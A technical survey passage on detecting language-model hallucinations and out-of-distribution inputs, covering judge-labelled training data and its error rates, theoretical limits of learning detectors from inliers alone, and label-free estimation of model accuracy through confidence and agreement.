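Part of the trained detector's success may come from picking up whether the prompt contained evidence. GLM-5.1 marked 85.4% of Gemma 4's training answers as hallucinated when the prompt had no evidence, and 13.3% when it did. A detector that could tell only whether the prompt had contained evidence would reach an AUROC of about 86% on those answers. Separate scores for prompts with and without evidence would show how much the detector relies on this difference.

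*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to questions about pictures. Its judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, received the picture, the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. It estimated the probability that the model's answer agreed with the reference, contradicted it or could not be verified. If the last two probabilities together exceeded the first, the answer counted as a hallucination. After training, the detector does not need the judge because it uses only the answering model's internal signals.

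Long answers need finer labels because they can contain one false name among many true statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso and colleagues used web searches to label which tokens belonged to invented entities, such as people or products. They trained probes to flag such tokens while a model was writing. On long answers, including medical ones, the probes did far better than scores based on the model's uncertainty. Labelling only entities makes the labels easier to check by search, although the line between an entity and an ordinary claim is not always clear.

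### How often are the labels wrong?

Small human checks give very different estimates of how reliable machine labels are.

| Labelling method | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 with news evidence | 200 answers, one annotator | 86.5% agreement |
| Text-overlap rule on the same answers | 200 answers, one annotator | 59.5% agreement |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B with reference answers | 100 answers from each of four datasets | 95% to 99% agreement |

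The checks of the two judges aren't directly comparable. Fonseca and colleagues chose half their sample from answers on which the judge and the text-overlap rule disagreed. Those answers are probably harder than average, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may be higher than 86.5%. Tong and colleagues excluded ambiguous questions and faulty reference answers, which probably made agreement higher than it would be on the full training data.

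In the sample of 200, GLM-5.1 raised 20 false alarms and missed seven hallucinations. A training example shows how a false alarm can arise. The question asked who had been named Director of the Year at a film festival, and the evidence mentioned only "the 'Barbie' director". Gemma 4 correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but GLM-5.1 marked the answer as hallucinated, presumably because the name was not in the evidence. The label is defensible if answers are judged by their faithfulness to the reference, but a detector trained on such labels could learn to flag true statements.

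Tong and colleagues give an example of a missed error. A picture showed eight pages on a bed, and the model answered that there were at least six. The judge accepted this as consistent with the reference answer.

A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between kinds of error. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) studied invented figures in summaries of financial text. They used an automatic pattern-matching detector rather than a judge model. To check it, they compared its results with human labels for a sample of 50 outputs, using only the labels on which both labellers agreed.

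| Type of invented claim | Example | Missed by the detector | Agreement between the two people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 0.88 |
| Magnitude: an amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 0.66 |
| Implied: a trend or comparison without a figure | "revenue increased" | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 0.45 |

The detector did worst on the claims that people disagreed about most. Leaving out the disputed claims therefore removed more of the difficult ones from the lower rows.

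The 46.6% probably overstates how many false summaries the detector missed entirely. Of the 34 misses, 32 came from summaries of texts that contained no absolute amounts. In the full experiment, the detector found an invented currency amount in at least 90% of the summaries that the two main fine-tuned models wrote from such texts. The two people often disagreed about whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" should count as a second error. Many of the missed magnitudes may therefore have been in summaries that the detector had already flagged as overt errors.

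### What wrong labels do to a detector

Random labelling mistakes do surprisingly little harm if there is enough data. Let t be the probability that an answer is false, given its features. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a share a of true answers as false and a share b of false answers as true. The probability that the answer gets the label "false" is

a(1 − t) + (1 − b)t = a + (1 − a − b)t

This rises with t as long as a + b is below 1. A detector that learns to predict the judge's labels therefore ranks answers in the same order as one trained on perfect labels, much as a detector trained on wild data can rank inputs correctly without labels showing which are outliers. In the sample of 200 news answers, a was 20/113, or about 18%, and b was 7/87, or about 8%. A certainly true answer would then score 0.18 and a certainly false one 0.92, instead of 0 and 1, so the threshold has to allow for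 the narrower range.

The argument fails when mistakes depend on what the answer contains. If a judge rejects every true statement that goes beyond the evidence, the detector will learn to reject such statements too, and more data will reinforce the error. Combining labels from different sources, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps only when the sources don't make the same mistakes.

Testing a detector against the same judge that labelled its training data can hide the judge's mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues used GLM-5.1's labels for both training and testing. If the test labels contained mistakes at the rates found in the sample of 200, a detector that was always right would have an AUROC of only 86.5%, while one that copied all the judge's mistakes would score 100%. The real gap is probably smaller, because that sample contained unusually many hard cases.

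### The human work behind machine labels

Each of these methods moves human work to an earlier stage. For CriticGPT, contractors planted and described the bugs and rated the critiques. Outcome labels need problems with known answers. The news labels rely on published reports, the picture labels on reference answers that people wrote, and the entity labels on web pages. The judge models were trained on human text and usually also on human ratings of answers.

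Much of this work can be reused. A reference answer is tied to the question rather than to one model's reply, so a judge can use it to label the answers of every later model. Each new set of questions still needs its own reference answers.

The saving disappears when nobody has supplied a reference. One of the news questions asked for the name of a new restaurant in Rehoboth Beach, Delaware, and its evidence field was empty. OLMoE twice answered that there was no such restaurant, and Gemma 4 twice asked for more information. GLM-5.1 still labelled all four answers, marking OLMoE's as hallucinated and Gemma 4's as supported. Those labels may be sensible, but they depend on GLM-5.1's own knowledge and on how it treats a refusal to answer.

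### Do detectors trained by judges transfer to other errors?

Judges usually label mistakes that a model made naturally, so detectors trained on these labels avoid the gap between planted and natural errors. They can still fail on kinds of natural error that were not in their training data. However, Obeso and colleagues report that probes trained only on invented entities also detected wrong answers in mathematical reasoning, so the internal signals these probes use are not specific to names.

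Tong and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They trained detectors on HalLoc-VQA, whose labels cover objects and scenes, and tested them on HaloQuest, which includes questions with false premises, such as what colour a girl's earrings are when she isn't wearing any. AUROC was 50.8%, 39.3% and 41.2% for the three answering models, so two detectors did worse than chance. Detectors trained on HaloQuest scored between 71.3% and 82.9%.

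Some of this failure comes from the choice of training questions. Detectors trained on VQA v2, a broad collection of everyday questions about pictures, scored 66.4%, 75.9% and 71.7% on the same HaloQuest test.

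## When is detection without labelled outliers impossible?

Every kind of detector described so far misses some outliers or errors. Better features or more data would fix some of these failures, but learning theory shows that others would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. The proofs share the idea that if two situations produce the same training data but need different detectors, no method can succeed in both.

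### What it means for outlier detection to be learnable

Theorists call a task *learnable* if some method gets as close as desired to the best achievable result once it has enough examples. In ordinary classification with labelled examples, this is often possible whatever distribution the examples come from. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when it is possible for outlier detection, where the training data contain only inliers. Their main measure is a detector's *risk*. Leaving aside mistakes between known classes, this is the share of inputs that the detector gets wrong in use:

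risk = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate

Here π is the share of outliers among those inputs. The developer knows a collection of possible situations, each with its own inlier distribution and outlier distribution, but not which situation applies. Outlier detection is learnable for that collection if, as the number of training inliers grows, some method's expected risk approaches that of the best available detector at a guaranteed rate that is the same for every situation.

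If outliers look exactly like inliers, every detector will do badly, but a method still meets this standard if it does as well as possible.

### When inliers and outliers overlap

Overlap between normal inputs and outliers can still make the task unlearnable, because the best detector then depends on how common outliers are, and training data without outliers doesn't show that. Suppose a sensor reads 20 degrees whether a machine is healthy or faulty. If 10% of machines are faulty, accepting every reading is wrong 10% of the time and flagging every reading is wrong 90% of the time. If 90% are faulty, flagging every reading is better. Readings from healthy machines alone can't show which choice is right. Fang and colleagues proved that no method works for every pair of normal and outlier distributions, unless there is only one available way to divide inputs into accepted and flagged.

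AUROC doesn't depend on π, but it has a similar problem. Suppose half the inliers are at point A and half are at point B, with all the outliers at one of the two. If the outliers are at A, the best detector gives A the higher score. An outlier then scores higher than the inliers at B and ties with those at A, so the AUROC is 75%. The same detector has an AUROC of 25% if the outliers are at B. Giving both points the same score guarantees 50%, and no other choice guarantees more, however many inliers the developer collects.

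Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that some problems with overlap become learnable, as measured by risk, if the developer knows π in advance.

### A gap too small to notice

Detection can be impossible even when inliers and outliers never overlap, as an example from Garov and Chaudhuri shows. The inliers cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly except for a tiny gap, and every outlier falls at a single point inside the gap. A detector that flagged only that point would be perfect. But if the gap is a millionth of the interval wide, a sample of 1,000 from a distribution *without* the gap would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a point there. The training data therefore look the same whether the gap is at 0.2, at 0.7 or absent.

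Let v be the share of the interval that the trained detector accepts. Its false-alarm rate is almost exactly 1 − v. Its miss rate, averaged over all the places where the gap could be, is v, because the training data give no hint of the gap's position. The average risk is therefore about

(1 − π)(1 − v) + πv

When π is 10%, this equals 0.9 − 0.8v, which is lowest at v = 1, where it is 0.1. No method can guarantee a lower risk than a detector that accepts everything, even though a perfect detector exists. Garov and Chaudhuri state a slightly weaker limit, π(1 − π), which is 9% here. Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem, since the gap could always be narrower.

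The example also shows that limiting the flexibility of the detectors is not enough to make outlier detection learnable, although it is enough in ordinary classification. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way. Each detector in this example rejects one point of the interval. The family can accept or reject any single point, but no detector can reject two points at once, so the VC dimension is 1. The gap example therefore disproves a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for outlier detection if the family always includes a perfect detector.

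Fang and colleagues also proved that detectors developers use, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy score of a fully connected network, can learn to handle every non-overlapping pair of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. A method that accepted the pictures it had seen and flagged all others would never miss an outlier, but it would raise many false alarms until it had seen nearly every normal picture.

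### Conditions that make detection possible

Positive results require assumptions that rule out such gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri compare several assumptions and distinguish two kinds of learnability. Under *uniform* learnability, which matches the definition above, the developer can say in advance how many training inliers will be enough for a given accuracy in every situation. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the number depends on the situation, and the method may keep collecting examples until it can safely stop, which it must eventually do.

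| Assumption about inliers and outliers | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| Every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every inlier | Yes | Only if the inliers fit in a region of known size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one group changes gradually | Yes | Only if the inliers fit in a region of known size |
| They don't overlap, and the inliers occupy a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
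| As in the previous row, and the inliers have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even in a region of known size |

The distinction matters in the second row. For example, 3,000 places might all be more than τ apart, with equal shares of the inliers in a random 2,000 of them and the outliers in the other 1,000. A method's 1,000 training examples then cover at most half of the inlier places, and it can't tell the rest from the outlier places. If it accepts all the uncovered places, it misses every outlier, and if it rejects them, it raises false alarms on at least half the inliers. More examples would help, but the problem returns when there are more places, so no fixed number of examples is always enough. A method that can keep collecting examples can avoid the problem by testing its detector on fresh inliers and stopping when false alarms become rare.

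In the third row, a limit on how quickly density can change replaces the distance τ. If the density of outliers changes gradually, few outliers lie close to the inliers, so a detector can accept small neighbourhoods around the training examples. If the density of inliers changes gradually, few inliers lie close to the outliers, so a detector can accept only the regions where training examples are common. In both cases, the developer has to know the limit.

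A *convex* region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a detector can safely accept everything between the training examples. On a line, it accepts everything from the lowest example to the highest. After 99 examples from a continuous distribution, the next inlier has a 2% chance of falling outside that range. In two dimensions, the approach fails if nearly all the inliers lie on the edge of a disc, because the training examples then form the corners of a polygon and almost every new inlier falls outside it. The last row of the table excludes this case by requiring the inliers to have a density, which leaves none exactly on the edge. Inliers can still lie arbitrarily close to the edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

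Fang and colleagues consider a developer who knows that the inliers follow one of a finite list of distributions. With enough data, a method can identify which one. If the input space is bounded, detection is then learnable exactly when each inlier distribution has a single detector that performs close to the best possible against every outlier distribution that might occur with those inliers. Here, too, the developer has to know something about the outliers in advance.

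### Accepting everything near a training example

The method behind the second row accepts an input if at least one training example is within a distance τ and flags it otherwise, so it is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold τ. If every outlier is more than τ from every inlier, the method's only mistakes are false alarms, which become rarer as the training examples cover more of the inliers.

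For a single measurement between 0 and 1 with τ = 0.1, every possible value is within τ of one of five examples, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With ten such measurements, and distance defined as the largest difference in any one of them, the same grid takes 5¹⁰ examples, or about 9.8 million.

Random examples don't arrive in such convenient places, so the method needs many more of them. Divide the space into M cells, each small enough for any example inside it to cover the whole cell. Cells that each contain less than a share ε/M of the inliers contain less than ε altogether, so the method can afford to miss them. The chance that N random examples all miss a particular larger cell is at most exp(−εN/M). Adding up these chances over all the cells shows that the false-alarm rate is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

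N ≥ (M/ε) ln(M/δ)

With ε and δ both at 5%, this gives about 1,060 examples for the interval, where M is 10. In ten dimensions, M is 10¹⁰ and the number rises to about 5.2 trillion.

These numbers apply when inliers can lie anywhere in the space. If all ten measurements always have the same value, the inliers lie along a diagonal line and five well-placed examples are enough again. Measurements in real data are often strongly related, which probably helps explain why nearest-neighbour detectors can work with thousands of examples.

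Choosing τ is a more basic difficulty, because the inliers contain no information about it. If some outliers are only 0.05 from the inliers, a method that uses τ = 0.1 can accept them. The distance must also use features that separate the two groups. If a network represents dogs almost exactly as it represents cats, no useful τ exists. Fang and colleagues describe the theory of outliers that closely resemble inliers as an open question, which Garov and Chaudhuri's results on gradually changing densities partly answer.

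### How much a stronger assumption can save

A developer who knows the shape of the normal region may need far fewer examples. Suppose each of the ten measurements has its own normal range, with unknown limits, and an input is an outlier if any measurement falls outside its range. The normal region is then a ten-dimensional box. A method can accept the smallest box that contains all the training examples. This box lies inside the true one, so the method never misses an outlier. A calculation like the previous one, with the 20 sides of the box in place of the M cells, gives

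N ≥ (20/ε) ln(20/δ)

At the same 5% settings, about 2,400 examples are enough, compared with 5.2 trillion for the distance method. Neither method uses labelled outliers. The reduction comes entirely from assuming that the true region is a box. If it isn't, the guarantee against missed outliers no longer holds.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the general theory of learning from positive examples alone, which here are the inliers. The developer knows a family of possible normal regions that includes the true one. The natural method accepts an input only if every region in the family that contains all the training examples also contains the input. Learning is possible exactly when the set of all finite intersections of regions in the family has finite VC dimension.

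Boxes meet this condition because the intersection of two boxes is another box (or empty). Regions on one side of a straight line do not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, and the class of all such polygons has infinite VC dimension. For example, if points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others, so normal examples at the other points cannot establish whether that one is normal.

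Suppose the detector must itself belong to the family, and each region in the family consists of the same large set plus one extra point. After seeing examples from the large set alone, a method has to accept one of the extra points without knowing which is normal. A random choice from a long list is unlikely to be the point where the outliers are, but if the method follows a fixed rule, the outliers could be at exactly the point it chooses. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) proved in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that, for a family of this kind, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether any fixed rule works, although a random one does. This can happen only with uncountably many possible inputs, so it has no direct consequences for digital data.

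### Learning to detect falsehoods from true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved a comparable limit for language in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They assume a countable list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. A detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a language model can produce any given statement. The detector must decide whether the language model can produce anything false. It may change its verdict, but after some finite time it must always be right.

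In 1967 Gold studied *language identification*, in which a learner sees the same stream of examples and has to name the right set on the list. Karbasi and colleagues proved that hallucination detection is possible for a list exactly when language identification is.

A learner that has identified the set of true statements can detect hallucinations by comparing the language model's possible outputs with that set, one by one. Conversely, a learner with a working hallucination detector can identify the true set by treating each candidate on the list as if it were a language model and running the detector on it. The learner rules out a candidate when a true statement missing from it appears in the stream, or when the detector flags it for containing a false statement. Eventually, the first candidate to survive both tests is the true set.

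Gold showed that identification can fail even for a simple list of possible sets: the set of all natural numbers and, for each n, the set of numbers from 1 to n. This becomes a question about hallucination if the number k stands for the statement "this series has an episode k". The true set is then the numbers from 1 to n if the series has n episodes, and all the natural numbers if it never ends. A language model that affirms the statement for every k is correct only if the series never ends.

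Someone can defeat any detector by choosing the order of the examples. They repeat statement 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because the series might have only one episode. They then repeat statement 2 until it reports another, which it must do because the series might have only two episodes, and continue with 3, 4 and so on. Every number eventually appears, so this is a valid stream of examples for the endless series, in which the language model never hallucinates. Yet the detector reports hallucinations infinitely many times.

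The problem arises only because the list includes the endless series. Without it, a learner could guess that the highest number so far is the last episode, and would eventually be right. Angluin proved the general condition in 1980. Each set on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite selection of its members that isn't fully contained in any of the set's proper subsets on the list. The endless series, which is the set of all natural numbers, has no tell-tale because any finite selection also fits a series that ends at the selection's highest number.

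Correctly labelled false statements make detection possible for every countable list. Every statement eventually appears with a label, "true" or "false". The detector uses only the "false" labels, and reports a hallucination once it sees a statement labelled "false" that the language model can produce. If the series has 50 episodes, statement 51 eventually appears with that label, and the detector reports a hallucination. If the series never ends, no "false" label appears, and the detector is right from the start to report none.

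Producing true statements is easier than checking them in this setting, because a generator can be cautious and leave out many true statements, while a hallucination detector has to judge whatever another model might produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for every countable list of infinite sets, an algorithm can learn from true examples alone to produce only new true statements after some finite time, as recounted in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026). Panigrahi and colleagues found that some uncountable lists allow generation only if errors continue for ever, although the share of steps with errors can fall to zero.

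### Pairs of statements that disagree

Some datasets consist of pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, with no label for which one. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on such pairs, each made up of a claim and its negation. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows what a learner can identify from an endless stream of such pairs.

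If exactly one statement in each pair is true, exactly one is false. The set of true statements and its complement therefore both contain one statement from each pair. The ambiguity in CCS about which end of its direction means "true" is a special case of this.

There can be far more than two possible labellings. If we draw a line between the statements in each pair, the statements form connected groups. Within a group, one correct label determines all the others. For example, if A and B have opposite labels, and so do B and C, then A and C have the same label. But a label in one group gives no information about the labels in another. A hundred claims, each paired only with its own negation, form 100 separate groups and allow 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, or about 10³⁰. CCS narrows these down by assuming that one direction in the model's activations separates true from false in every pair.

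Knowing which sets are possible can also resolve the ambiguity. Li and colleagues proved that a learner can identify the true set from pairs exactly when the list of possible sets meets two conditions. First, the learner must be able to identify the true set from true statements alone. Second, if neither of two sets on the list contains the other, they must share at least one statement and together include every statement.

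The second condition fails for truth and popular belief. Each includes some claims that the other excludes, but both exclude "Paris is not in France", so together they don't include every statement. If the popular beliefs are consistent, every pair of a claim and its negation fits both sets. Even an unlimited supply of such pairs can't show which set is true, so a method needs other information to tell them apart.

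Pairs work well in special cases. If exactly one statement is false, it appears in every pair, so two different pairs are enough to identify it. Li and colleagues showed that a learner can find it even if the stream contains any finite number of wrong pairs. But a single mistake is enough to make a learner fail if it sees only supposedly true statements. If the false statement appears among them, the stream contains every statement, and any of them could be the false one.

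### What follows for real detectors

The impossibility theorems apply to methods that have to work in every situation in a collection, including situations designed to defeat them, so they don't imply that any particular detector will fail. Real outliers aren't deliberately placed where detectors will miss them. The best inlier-only scores on NINCO, for example, did far better than chance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and they propose studying average cases as well as the worst one.

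The theorems show why a developer can't certify a detector with inliers alone. The inliers would look the same whether the nearest outlier was 0.2 or 0.02 away. Evidence for a minimum distance has to come from actual outliers or from knowledge of how the data arise. For instance, an engineer may know that a broken part always differs from a sound one by at least a millimetre.

The theorems also don't apply to many methods in use, because these methods learn from more than inliers. Wild data contains real outliers, so if the outliers were different, the training data would usually be different too. Borrowed outliers and pretrained networks add outside information. A language model's training text includes corrections, fact-checks and lists of myths, so a detector built on the model can draw on falsehoods that people have already identified.

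The hallucination theorem also depends on requiring the detector to judge everything a language model could ever produce. For any single statement, a detector could report a hallucination until the statement appeared among the true examples. Its verdict would always be right in the end, but it would reject every true statement it hadn't yet seen. The positive result for detectors given labelled falsehoods is just as remote from practice, because the falsehood that shows that a language model hallucinates could arrive after a billion others. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a reliable detector needs.

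Karbasi and colleagues interpret their result as support for feedback from experts, but the proof requires only that the labels are correct, so they can also come from planted mistakes and automatic checks. The proof doesn't cover wrong labels. Under its simple rule, one true statement labelled "false" could make the detector permanently classify a faultless language model as faulty. Judge models do make such mistakes, as GLM-5.1 did with the news answers. Karbasi and colleagues list detection with unreliable "false" labels as an open question.

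## Can a model's error rate be measured without labelled errors?

Developers can choose between two models, or decide whether a classifier still works at a new hospital, by estimating what share of the outputs are wrong, without knowing which ones.

Counting errors can be easier than finding them, because a detector's false alarms and missed errors may cancel out. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a detector flags 100, it gives the right error rate even if only 40 of its flags are correct. Counting can also be harder. A detector with an AUROC of 100% ranks every wrong answer above every right one, but the ranking alone doesn't show how many answers are wrong.

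### Counting low-confidence predictions

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence. If its top class has an average probability of 90%, the estimate is 90%. This usually overstates accuracy on new kinds of data, where neural networks tend to be overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which corrects for this with labelled inliers:

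1. Take labelled inliers that the classifier did not train on, and measure its error rate on them.
2. Compute a confidence score for each one, such as the maximum softmax probability.
3. Choose a threshold so that the share of these inliers scoring below it equals the error rate.
4. Count the share of unlabelled new inputs that score below the same threshold. This is the estimated error rate on the new data.

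Suppose a classifier assigns ten labelled photographs confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.55, and is wrong about those at 0.95 and 0.55. Its error rate is 20%, so ATC sets a threshold that two of the ten photographs fall below, such as 0.70. If 310 of 1,000 new photographs score below 0.70, ATC estimates an error rate of 31%.

Only one of the two errors among the ten photographs falls below the threshold, but the correct prediction at 0.62 does too. The number of predictions below the threshold therefore equals the number of errors. On new data, ATC's estimate of the error rate is accurate if there are still as many correct predictions below the threshold as wrong ones above it.

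The table shows how far, in percentage points, three methods' estimates were from the true accuracy in the 2022 experiments. The middle method trains two networks with different random seeds and uses their disagreement rate as the estimated error rate.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, other natural photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
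| ImageNet, artificially corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are broad and the new data contain varieties that were absent from training, as if a class called "dog" now included unfamiliar breeds. ATC is still the best of the three methods there, but its estimates are typically off by 11 or 18 points, which makes them of little use for deciding whether a classifier is safe to keep running. The estimates are probably off because the network makes confident errors on many unfamiliar varieties, which adds errors above the threshold without adding correct predictions below it.

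Garg and colleagues also studied a simplified classifier that relies on one informative and one misleading feature. Given enough data, ATC's accuracy estimate was exactly right when only the strength of the misleading feature changed. The estimate was too high when the informative feature covered a narrower range in the new data.

### Agreement-on-the-line

ATC uses one classifier at a time, but a developer with several can also compare their predictions. Miller and colleagues found that plotting many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data often gives a straight line. A developer could use this line to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data, but fitting it requires labels for those data.

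Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to fit it without them. When the accuracies of neural networks fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other usually fall on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The basic method works as follows:

1. For each pair of networks, measure how often the two predict the same class, both on familiar data and on new data.
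2. Convert each rate with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.
3. Fit a line to the converted rates: Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b.
4. Put each network's accuracy on labelled familiar data into the same equation.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network that classifies 95% of clear photographs correctly has a converted accuracy of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.19, or 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

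A refined version also uses each network's own agreement rates on the new data. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on the eight datasets where the linear relationship held. On two others, images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, it was off by about 5 points, compared with about 12 for ATC. Plain average confidence was slightly more accurate than the refined version on the wildlife photographs, with an error of 4.5 points.

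Widely scattered agreement rates, like those on the tissue and wildlife images, are a sign that the method may be unreliable, and a developer can see them without labels. The method also works without a large collection of separately trained networks. Saved copies from different stages of a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 points on one dataset and 3.6 on another. But Baek and colleagues observed the match between the two lines without explaining it, and it did not hold for other types of classifier, such as random forests.

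### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Related measures of agreement can show where language models do well. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and the rate at which all three agreed had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between a measure of consistency and accuracy for the older model GPT-3.5, but describes the measure as an imperfect indicator. A high correlation helps a researcher identify the easier settings, but it isn't enough to calculate accuracy from an agreement rate.

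*Operadic consistency* (2026) makes that conversion for questions that require several steps of reasoning. It fits a line between consistency and accuracy on eleven models and uses the line to predict the accuracy of a twelfth, with an average error of about 3 points. However, the accuracies of the eleven models on the same dataset must already be known, and any reference answers used to grade them can usually be used to grade the twelfth as well. The method therefore saves the most work when people have to grade every answer by hand.

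Without such calibration, agreement can be badly misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. Each model answered each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the most common answer made up 89% of GPT-4.1's answers on average, but it was right only 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 82% and 52%. Agreement therefore overstated both models' accuracy and was higher for the less accurate one.

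Agreement also predicted individual errors poorly. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

The same unlabelled data can come from situations with different error rates, and better measures of confidence or agreement can't change that. Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease whenever a scan shows a shadow. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill, and shadows appear in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the classifier misdiagnoses 20% of patients. At a second hospital, 360 of 1,000 scans show a shadow, and nobody knows which patients are ill. At least two explanations fit that count, and they imply different error rates.

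- **The scans mean what they did before.** At the first hospital, 75% of patients with a shadow were ill, and so were 12.5% of those without one. If these rates still hold, the classifier wrongly diagnoses 90 healthy patients and misses 80 ill ones, an error rate of 17%.
- **The disease looks as it did before, but is rarer.** If only 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, 90 of them have a shadow, as do 270 of the 900 healthy patients, which again makes 360. The classifier now misses 10 ill patients and wrongly diagnoses 270 healthy ones, an error rate of 28%.

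The scans are identical in both scenarios, so any method that uses only the scans gives the same estimate in both and is wrong by at least 5.5 percentage points in one of them. Without any assumption about what stayed the same, the error rate could be anything from 0%, if the ill patients are exactly those with shadows, to 100%, if they are exactly those without.

Garg and colleagues proved more generally that a developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if the labelled old data, the unlabelled new data and the assumptions about the shift together determine how likely each label is for each new input. Either assumption in the hospital example would meet this condition, but no single method can be right under both.

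The same argument applies to agreement-on-the-line. If the labels changed and the inputs did not, the networks' predictions and agreement rates would stay the same, but their accuracies would change. A good fit to the agreement line is therefore evidence from past experience, not a guarantee, that the accuracy estimate is right.

Language models used as judges raise a similar problem. Many prefer longer answers, which can be a bias in one dataset and a useful signal in another. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length helped on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality, but made results worse on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where length had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings. The judge's verdicts alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

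### How shared mistakes mislead

A developer who estimates accuracy from agreement alone needs an assumption about how often models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p = 80%, the models agree 68% of the time. A developer who observes 68% agreement and knows that both models do better than chance can solve the equation for p and get 80%.

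Two independent models with 80% accuracy would both be wrong on 4% of questions. If they are both wrong on 12% instead, each errs alone on only 8%, so they disagree on 16% and agree on 84%. The equation then gives an estimated accuracy of 91%, although each model is right only 80% of the time. If they shared all their errors, the estimate would be 100%.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing old models with more accurate ones may therefore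 make agreement between models a less reliable sign of accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry about as much information as

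k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. With φ = 0.391 and k = 9, this is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 29 of those 319. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Some of those 29 answers may be defensible, because the sample was chosen to include questions on which people disagreed.

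More sophisticated ways of counting votes helped little. Neither the Dawid–Skene method nor a simpler weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Dawid–Skene estimates each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement, but it assumes that judges err independently given the true answer.

Agreement-on-the-line relies on how agreement changes between familiar and new data, so it doesn't require errors to be independent. It would still fail if the new data introduced a shared mistake. For instance, if fog caused every network to classify lorries as ships, agreement could stay high while accuracy fell.

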